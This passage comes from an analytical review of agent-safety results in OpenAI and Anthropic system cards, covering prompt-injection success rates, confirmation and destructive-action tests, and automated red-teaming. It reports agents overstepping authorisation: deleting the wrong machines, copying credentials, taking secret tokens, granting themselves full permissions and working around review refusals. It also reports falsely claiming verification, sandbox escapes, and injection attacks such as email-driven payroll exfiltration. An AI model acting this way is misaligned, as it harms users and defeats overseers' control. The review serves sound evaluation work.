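OpenAI generally explains such differences by saying that it compares new models with recent versions of old ones. The scores for the three older models are identical in April and July, which suggests that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 again and copied the rest. Other GPT-5.5 scores also changed, sometimes for the worse. Its score in simulated conversations about mental health, for example, fell from 98.1% to 82.0%. OpenAI may have changed the model after its release, or the tests may be less stable than three-digit scores suggest. Either way, anyone using these cards to compare models over time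 has to check which card each number came from.

### GPT-5.6: more autonomy and more overreach

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (which costs less) and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI published a preview card on 26 June 2026. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi called the preview "a light read" by his standards, because it lacked much of what he was used to finding in Anthropic's cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accompanied the general release on 9 July.

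Sol and Terra requested confirmation before 98% of financial transactions. That is still high, but earlier models, including ChatGPT agent and the o3 version of Operator on older tests, had scored 99% or 100%. Skipping confirmation in this category also costs the user money most directly. OpenAI did not discuss the change, and without the number of cases, readers cannot tell whether the decline is real or due to chance.

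Sol scored 83% for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, which had scored 90% in its own card. Terra scored 81% and Luna 73%. OpenAI explained that it had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them and to work more independently.

OpenAI also added a measure of the share of tasks in which the agent avoids damage and finishes the job correctly. This is useful because an agent that does nothing would score 100% on avoidance alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 44% on the combined measure. Sol's avoidance and combined scores imply that in 39% of tasks, it avoided damaging the user's data but did not finish the job correctly.

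The card is most informative when it describes particular failures during OpenAI's own use. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. In another case, Sol needed access to cloud files, so it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine. In a third, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it hadn't.

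OpenAI concluded that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and advised people to supervise it during long coding tasks. These accounts serve the same purpose as the Operator card's account of five serious errors. The ChatGPT agent card had no equivalent. They also show a limit of the confirmation scores, because the published confirmation test covers computer use, and Sol was doing coding work when it removed files from the wrong machines without asking.

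### The injection results added in August

On 9 July, OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra resisted 100% of the connector attacks and Luna 99.9%. It also introduced a test with stronger attacks through search and function calls, on which Sol scored 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% on the new test, compared with 97.8% on the older function-call attacks in its own card. The tests differ, but the gap fits OpenAI's earlier warning about using training data.

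Six days later, OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that its latest models scored too close to perfect on commonly used tests for those tests to show further progress. In response, it trained GPT-Red to attack other models. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting while still completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods.

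GPT-Red attacked more successfully than people did. OpenAI recreated scenarios from an earlier public challenge, which it had not used to train GPT-Red, and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human attackers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red also successfully attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

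On 3 August, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card. The tests covered direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool. In both, the attacker controlled a single message. Two days later, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

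OpenAI had already highlighted the 0.05% in its July post as evidence of progress. The result for indirect attacks is more relevant to someone who uses an agent, and for Sol it was about 75 times higher. It also showed a measurable weakness where the earlier score had appeared perfect, which makes it a better baseline for future models. Luna did best of the three models against GPT-Red's indirect attacks but worst on the July test of search and function calls.

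The rates are averages over individual attempts. If each attempt on Sol independently had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 50% chance in 18. These estimates are probably too high because scenarios differ in difficulty. OpenAI's 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios rather than attempts, so it can't be compared with the 3.77%.

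It is also unclear how well the results apply to other attackers. GPT-Red is stronger than most people who might plant text on a web page, which makes the test demanding. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different automated attacker, or a person with a new idea, might succeed more often. These are also model-level results, so they don't show how much damage a successful attack would do, which depends on the accounts and tools the agent could use.

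OpenAI published another card in August, for an update to Sol in ChatGPT. It includes a prompt injection test, but its safety chapter has no tests of confirmations or destructive actions. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, which covers a fast chat model. Only the July card reports how often Sol requested confirmation before spending money.

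## February 2025 to November 2026: agent safety chapters in Claude system cards

Anthropic had no standalone agent cards to replace. It had reported on computer use in model documents since the October 2024 addendum, and from February 2025 it did so in the system cards for its new models. Unlike the addendum, these cards gave success rates for prompt injection with and without safeguards. Over the next 21 months, Anthropic tested more kinds of agents and gave attackers more attempts, but it changed its tests so often that readers can rarely compare a result across models.

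### Computer use in the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 cards

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* came out in February 2025, a month after OpenAI's Operator card. Three of its roughly 40 pages cover computer use. Anthropic's testers gave Claude harmful tasks, some adapted from misuse the company had seen since the October beta. Claude was more willing than its predecessor to continue with these tasks and sometimes looked for a legitimate motive behind them. Anthropic responded by changing the standing instructions for computer use, and it could remove the tool from accounts that broke its rules. The card does not report how often Claude refused.

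The system card includes figures for prompt injection. Anthropic built 176 tasks in areas such as coding, web browsing and email, each containing an attack such as a pop-up or hidden text. Claude avoided 74% of the attacks without mitigations and 88% with them. In one illustrated failure, the user asked Claude to look at a website and report what it recommended. Claude followed the site's directions to the user's private cookies, which can keep a person logged in, and pasted them into the attacker's page.

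Attacks had succeeded against Operator's model in 23% of 31 scenarios, and they succeeded against Claude without mitigations in 26% of 176. The similarity means little because OpenAI had picked attacks that had worked before, while Anthropic had written deliberately difficult ones. Anthropic also reported a 0.5% false positive rate for its defences. The card doesn't define the unit, but if the rate applies to whole tasks, Claude would wrongly halt about one harmless task in 200.

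Anthropic (2025) published the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. It expanded the injection test to about 600 scenarios, and Willison reproduced the results on his blog.

| Avoided prompt injection in computer use | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |

Willison pointed out that Sonnet 3.7 had done better than Opus 4 when both ran without safeguards. He also thought that letting one attack in ten through was "still really bad". Sonnet 3.7's scores are the same as in February, although the test had more than tripled in size. That may be a coincidence, but if Anthropic reused the February results, the table compares models on different sets of attacks.

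The Claude 4 card also shows that an error can remain in one document after it has been corrected in another. Anthropic published the correct figures for a coding test on 5 August, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't replace the wrong ones in the original card until 2 September. The card's changelog records both dates.

### Malicious requests in the Sonnet 4.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September, has a seven-page chapter on "agentic safety" in a document of about 150 pages. The chapter begins with harmful requests to coding agents. Anthropic gave the model 150 forbidden coding requests, with the same tools as in its capability tests and no extra safeguards. Sonnet 4.5 failed on two of them, compared with about 16 for Sonnet 4.

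A second set of tests used the tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some requests were openly malicious, such as one for a script that encrypts all of a victim's files and demands payment. Others sounded innocent but involved malware, such as a request to improve the error handling in a file containing malicious code. A third group asked for legitimate help with similar files, such as a report on how a piece of malware behaves. Claude was supposed to refuse the first two kinds and help with the third.

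| Test in Claude Code | Sonnet 4, no safeguards | Sonnet 4, with safeguards | Sonnet 4.5, no safeguards | Sonnet 4.5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused openly malicious requests | 80.0% | 98.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Refused to work on hidden malware | 77.0% | 95.3% | 52.4% | 96.3% |
| Helped with legitimate security work | 54.3% | 79.3% | 87.0% | 91.6% |

Without safeguards, the new model was much more useful to defenders but much less likely to refuse hidden malware. A longer set of standing instructions in the harness and a reminder on each file to consider whether it was malicious together raised refusals of hidden malware from 52.4% to 96.3%. A developer who builds a different coding agent on Sonnet 4.5 should expect a refusal rate closer to 52.4% unless they add similar text.

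Anthropic published results with and without safeguards, which showed developers that the newer model depended more on its harness. Developers could not have seen this from the results with safeguards alone, on which the two models look almost equal.

### Prompt injection by surface

The rest of the chapter deals with hostile content. Anthropic divides its injection tests by surface, the type of connection through which an attack reaches the agent. The Sonnet 4.5 card covers three surfaces: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to services such as email; computer use; and tool use, which in this test meant running commands in a terminal. Anthropic ran each test with and without a classifier that tries to detect and halt attacks.

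| Attacks prevented | Test cases | Sonnet 4, model alone | Sonnet 4, with classifier | Sonnet 4.5, model alone | Sonnet 4.5, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 70 to 110 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Computer use | 70 to 110 | 74.3% | 82.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Tool use | 500 | 90.6% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 99.4% |

Claude was by far the most vulnerable during computer use. In this test, it clicked and typed in a virtual machine, where it could encounter compromised files or websites. For example, a user might ask it to summarise unread emails, and one of the emails would tell it to forward the latest payroll to an outside address. An attack succeeded if Claude left its task to follow the hostile instructions.

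The four computer-use percentages are consistent with a set of 109 cases. If that was the size, 28 attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4 and 24 against Sonnet 4.5 without the classifier, and 19 succeeded against each with it. Anthropic fairly described Sonnet 4.5's own resistance as "slightly improved", but the results with the classifier did not improve.

The classifier also helped more in the terminal, where it cut successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 20 to three, than in computer use, where it stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Hostile text may be harder to recognise in a screenshot than in a file. The terminal attacks may also have been easier to detect because they were synthetic, whereas Anthropic built the computer-use attacks by hand. The chapter gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, although the card for Claude 3.7 had included one.

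These results aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier cards, because Anthropic had used three different test sets in eight months. In May, Sonnet 4 had avoided 69% of attacks without safeguards and 86% with them. In the later test, the same model avoided 74.3% and 82.6%. Someone who compared only the headline numbers, 88% for Claude 3.7 and 82.6% for Sonnet 4.5, could wrongly conclude that Claude had become easier to hijack.

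Gray Swan, the security firm that also tested GPT-5, ran an outside benchmark on 23 models from Anthropic and other developers. The firm tried to make agents leak confidential data, adopt harmful goals, produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions such as making payments. It counted the scenarios in which an attack succeeded on the first attempt and within ten attempts. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the comparison. An outside benchmark like this is better than Anthropic's internal test sets for comparing companies, since every model is tested with the same attacks.

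Much of what the card says about agents is outside the agentic safety chapter. The alignment assessment is about nine times as long and includes tests for sabotage and blackmail, and findings from monitoring early use of Claude Code. These concern what an agent might do on its own initiative. The agentic safety chapter has no test of how often Claude asks before taking a risky action or makes an ordinary mistake, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

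### Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, followed in October. Six of its roughly 40 pages are on agentic safety, covering malicious coding, Gray Swan's benchmark and Anthropic's internal injection tests. Anthropic refers readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for details of its general safety testing methods, so this full system card partly works like an addendum. Haiku 4.5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, but its resistance to misuse and attack matters because Anthropic promoted it for computer use and for jobs in which many copies work in parallel.

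The Claude Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, is 150 pages long (dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025). Its agentic safety chapter had grown to ten pages, and Anthropic had made two important additions. It added a test of harmful requests in computer use, which the Sonnet 4.5 card had lacked, and tests of coding, computer use and browsing against adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to what the agent does.

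HackerNoon lists refusal rates for malicious computer use without mitigations. Opus 4.5 refused 88.4% of the requests, Sonnet 4.5 86.1% and Haiku 4.5 77.7%. Operator refused 97% of illicit tasks in OpenAI's January test, but Anthropic and OpenAI used different requests, and Operator's first release was especially cautious.

An agent's safety can depend on whose interests a test protects. Anthropic's launch announcement, which dave.engineer quotes, describes a benchmark in which the model acts for an airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets. The expected response was a refusal, but Opus 4.5 upgraded the passenger's cabin and then changed the flight, which the rules allowed for the better ticket. Anthropic called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". It helped the passenger, but an airline that had meant to rule out such changes might call it a failure to follow instructions.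 A similar workaround for a rule about refunds or payments would be a safety problem.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's benchmark show how misleading a single-attempt attack success rate can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attackers succeeded as much as 92% of the time.

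If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed in 38% of scenarios within ten attempts and in 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In about two-thirds of the scenarios, the first ten attempts all failed. Attackers succeeded in 44% of those remaining scenarios during the next 90 attempts, an average chance of about 0.65% per attempt.

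So the formula is close for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. Only repeated testing could have shown that attacks would keep failing in 37% of the scenarios. But an attacker who can choose a target will look for the weak scenarios, and a user doesn't know whether their own task resembles one. The 63% figure is therefore more useful than the 4.7% figure to a company deciding whether an agent can read email from strangers without supervision.

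### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can click, type and fill in forms for a user. This was much closer to Operator than the computer-use beta had been, because Anthropic now controlled the model, the harness and the product. But Anthropic published its safety figures in the launch post instead of a separate card. It reported that, in tests on 123 attack cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them.

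*From Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a set of notes that quotes the post, lists the main safeguards. Users could choose which websites Claude could access. Claude asked for approval before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and was beginning to test more advanced classifiers. Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for approval less often but kept some protections for very sensitive actions.

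Anthropic ran all its safety tests in autonomous mode. That was a cautious choice, because users in that mode have given up much of their control over the extension. But the 11.2% therefore doesn't include the benefit of ordinary confirmations, and the tests couldn't show how reliably Claude asked for them. Operator's card had separately reported a recall of 92% for Operator's confirmations.

The September card for Sonnet 4.5 had no browser test. The November card for Opus 4.5 included one, but it used adaptive attackers, a change from the August test. No later results can be compared directly with the August figures.

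Anthropic also published browser results in a post about its defences against prompt injection, accompanying the extension's wider launch. Anthropic explained that browsers are hard to defend partly because an agent that can visit addresses, fill in forms and download files gives an attacker many actions to exploit. The company's automated attacker tried and combined techniques that had worked before, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported the share of attempts that succeeded against four models.

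| Successful attacks on the browser extension | Model alone | Original safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In the August launch post, the original safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than half. Against the adaptive attacker, they cut it by 22% for Sonnet 4 and by only 5% for Opus 4.5. An attacker that keeps trying different techniques soon finds some that a fixed defence doesn't stop. The new safeguards cut successful attacks by more than 80% on most models, but Anthropic presumably knew the attacker's methods when it developed them.

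The table also shows that the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Haiku with the new safeguards was safer than Opus without them. Sonnet 4.5 on its own was no more resistant than Sonnet 4, which is consistent with the September card's finding of only slight improvement.

Opus 4.5's 1.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the chance that a determined attacker eventually gets in. Anthropic made between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each figure, so 1.4% represents roughly 31 to 45 successes. All of them could have occurred in one environment, or the attacker could have broken into nearly every environment once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success in every environment, 100 attempts per environment would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. The share of environments broken would have shown how the successes were distributed, and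 Gray Swan's benchmark reported that kind of figure for the same model.

### Opus 4.6: no successes in coding, many in computer use

The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February 2026, had grown to 212 pages, according to VentureBeat. It shows the largest difference so far in attack success between surfaces. In a coding environment, attackers had no success in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. Against an agent using a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

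A coding agent mostly reads text in a few predictable places, such as files and command output, while an agent that works from screenshots has to work out which of the adverts, pop-ups, emails and menus it sees come from its user. The different results are therefore plausible, but the computer-use test may have been small. The smallest set that fits both percentages is 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in 11 without safeguards and eight with them. If Anthropic used 14, the difference is three scenarios, and the true attack success rate with safeguards could be anywhere from about 29% to 82%.

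The high rates are still a serious warning, because even at the lower end of that range, a persistent attacker would break more than a quarter of scenarios with the safeguards on. Refusals of malicious computer use had also stopped improving, with HackerNoon reporting a rate of 88.3% for Opus 4.6, almost the same as for Opus 4.5.

VentureBeat treated publishing these numbers as a competitive advantage for Anthropic, because security teams could use them when deciding what to buy. It noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures. To show why such figures matter, it cited a Promptfoo test in which the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. The attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, but the result supports the case for testing more than one attempt.

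### New benchmarks in mid-2026

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. That is more than seven times the length of the Claude 3.7 card. Anthropic summarised the agent results in a short paragraph near the start. Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety, and had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The summary is helpful in such a long document, but it doesn't give the rates behind these rankings.

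The cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 added tests of whether the models would run influence operations autonomously, alongside tests of malicious coding and computer use. Earlier cards had tested whether Claude would help with such campaigns in conversation. An agent could also carry out the work, so a model's refusal to write one false post is weak evidence that it would refuse to manage a whole campaign.

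Anthropic reported that Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection improved most in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of attacks, with one attempt each, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. Repeated attempts would make the result stronger. The article describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the company's safeguards were on. Developers with a different browser agent might not get the same result.

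Anthropic also stopped using the Gray Swan benchmark that had produced Opus 4.5's 63%. Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score, TechFeed reports, so the benchmark could no longer measure much progress. Anthropic developed a replacement with Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

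One scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%, so the 2.0% is presumably an average over many possible groups of 15 attacks. The attacks come from a fixed collection, which makes comparisons between models fair but leaves out attackers who adapt. The improvement over Opus 4.8 looks real, since both models took the same test. The 2% success rate against Opus 5 isn't comparable with the 63% against Opus 4.5, because the attacks were different and attackers had 15 attempts instead of 100.

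The Opus 5 card also shows that the product can affect safety even in ordinary conversation. Anthropic found that the Claude app's instructions made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without them.

### The Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A single system card covers both, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, also covered both 5.1 versions.

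In the June card, Anthropic applied Mythos 5's agent results to the other version, Fable 5, "by extension". This is safer for some tests than for others. It is reasonable for prompt injection, because Fable's additional safeguards target dangerous knowledge and wouldn't necessarily detect a hijacked shopping task. For malicious coding, Fable may refuse more requests than the shared result suggests, because its cybersecurity safeguards could block some that the model itself would accept.

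The 5.2 card still has a chapter on agentic safety. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that follows the card's numbering, lists sections on malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection. The alignment chapter also has information about agents, covering the model's behaviour in pilot use, its willingness to publish harmful content to the public registries from which programmers download code, and its attempts to escape from a sandbox. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

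This arrangement separates agents that obey the wrong person from agents that overstep on their own. The distinction is useful to researchers, but a company that wants to run Claude on its servers needs both chapters, because a sandbox escape could do as much damage as a successful injection. The card also presents part of the misalignment question as an update, and the fuller argument is in Anthropic's separate risk reports.

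Models may also notice that they are in a controlled test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the card's results on this problem. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audit that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring how often this happens, but objects that the card hardly estimates how it changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

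The 43% comes from alignment audits, so it can't be applied directly to the injection results. But any agent test that uses an invented inbox or a mock website raises the same doubt. A model that recognises the setup might be more careful than it would be with a real user's email, and a low failure rate would then understate the risk.

### Agent products released between model cards

Anthropic publishes its evaluation results in system cards "released with each new model family". This schedule works well for model tests but badly for products released at other times, such as Claude for Chrome. Anthropic published a post for Claude for Chrome users in August, and the next Sonnet card did not cover the browser.

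The schedule doesn't explain every omission. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that tests before the launch of computer use in October 2024 had found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. But the addendum released with that launch gives no measurements of this risk.

Anthropic later let Claude Code operate a user's computer. According to Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks*, Anthropic blocked some applications by default, including trading platforms, and trained the model to avoid moving money or entering sensitive data. Anthropic warned that these safeguards were "not absolute" and that Claude could see anything on the screen, so it advised people not to use the feature with sensitive information.

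This product combined a coding agent with computer use, where Claude had been easiest to attack. Opus 4.6's perfect result in a coding environment would be a poor guide to the product's security, because Claude Code could now encounter hostile text in any window the user had open. The computer-use results are more relevant, but Anthropic obtained them in a test harness, and they don't show how many attacks would be prevented by blocking applications. A user deciding whether to turn the feature on would need an attack success rate for Claude Code with its own permissions and default settings.

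## September 2026: an agent documented in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, a month after OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The card is a general model card, with chapters on subjects such as health advice, factual errors and catastrophic risks, but it also covers agents at length. The launch version has about two pages on prompt injection and 23 on alignment, and most of the alignment tests concern what Astra does when it has tools. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra, whereas Operator and ChatGPT agent had each received their own card.

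### Agent tests in the alignment chapter

Several tests cover what the agent does when something blocks it. In Codex, a safeguard called auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands and can refuse them. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks in which auto-review had just refused a command, then counted attempts to repeat the command or get around the refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such attempts in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so they are better evidence of behavior in unfamiliar situations than GPT-5.4's injection scores, which came from the same data as its training.

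UK AISI got less reassuring results when it gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only two of 500 runs. Astra often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Those requests would have counted as successes in a test of confirmation recall. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, so UK AISI could not tell how the model would treat real systems.

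OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let each model produce the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, gave it every available permission across the connected systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

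OpenAI revised the card several times in its first month, and the change log dates each revision. On 9 September, OpenAI renamed a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, removed a plot from it, and warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected some health scores and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The appendix includes results from revised alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 7.3% in the revised auto-review test, compared with 5% in the original.

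In one hacking test, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. It developed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face in which hard problems from the same benchmark played a central part. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets at a rate of 48% in its launch announcement, 55.4% in the card's main text and 59.6% in the appendix. Astra's rate was zero in all three, so the comparison between the two models holds. But anyone comparing a later model with GPT-5.6 Sol will have to choose among three baselines.

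### Workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy

The GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards reported how often a model asked for approval before a risky action. The safety and alignment chapters of the Astra card instead report how often the model did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI tested each model in realistic versions of workplace software, including email, messaging, project management and sales tools. It deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files or accounts that were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely.

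OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy like the one it introduced with GPT-5.4. Users get the policy by default.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
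| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, but Sol with the policy still did worse than Astra without it. The policy made little difference for Astra, whose rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If it used separate samples, it would have needed about 15,000 runs in each condition for that drop to clearly exceed chance.

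Astra's safer behaviour therefore comes mostly from the model, which benefits developers who write their own policies. The policy helped most with Sol's transactions and least with Astra's data leaks, probably because an agent can identify a purchase before making it but may attach the wrong file to an email without detecting any reason to ask first.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions. In the workplace test, with the policy on, it still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases. The tasks differ and the newer ones are harder by design, but a user who had read only the July figure would probably have expected fewer unauthorised transactions.

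Unlike the GPT-5.6 card's test of destructive actions, the workplace test has no completion rate alongside the 3.0%, so an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0%. The Astra card also doesn't give the share of tasks in which Astra asked for approval it didn't need.

OpenAI compared Astra with Anthropic's models only in the launch announcement. It ran the models in a generic harness, without a confirmation policy or auto-review, on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review lowered Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. Using the same harness for every model is fair as a test of models, but it doesn't show how Claude would behave in Anthropic's own products, where Anthropic's safeguards would apply.

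### Prompt injection: older tests dropped and an outside benchmark added

OpenAI stopped reporting the connector test, which it had used since GPT-5.4, and the test of search and function calls, which it had introduced only in July. It said recent models scored too close to perfect on both tests to show progress. This was clearly true of the connector test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100%, but it is less obvious for the other, on which Sol had scored 91.0%. NeuralTrust, a security company, had singled out that lower score because agents do much of their work through function calls. Astra may well have scored close to perfect on that test, but OpenAI did not publish its score.

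Saturation is a good reason to build a harder test, but the old test is still worth running because it can reveal a decline. GPT-5.5's lower connector score in April was visible only because OpenAI was still using a test on which GPT-5.4 had scored almost perfectly. One line with Astra's scores would have preserved that check, but the connector series ends with GPT-5.6, and the test of search and function calls appears in only one generation of cards.

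The internal tests that remain use GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of its indirect attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, and OpenAI calls that test saturated too.

OpenAI had expanded its use of GPT-Red in Astra's training, so Astra had practised against this kind of attacker. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It does not mention a similar precaution for prompt injection.

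Gray Swan provided an external test using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed to cause harmful actions such as stealing data or moving money. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was now publishing injection results by number of attempts, which VentureBeat had found missing from its cards earlier in the year.

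This is a reduction of about two-thirds, much smaller than the improvement against GPT-Red. The benchmark also implies a higher single-attempt success rate against Astra than OpenAI's own test does. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't exceed 15 times the average single-attempt rate, so if attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, that average was at least 0.57%, nearly three times the 0.21% in the GPT-Red test. The most likely explanation is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks by people.

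Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts doesn't show that it is four times as resistant as Astra, because the two models faced different sets of attacks. OpenAI also doesn't explain which safeguards were on in the "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra that Gray Swan tested, so it is unclear how much of the result would carry over to a developer's own harness.

### Why OpenAI retested Astra for dots

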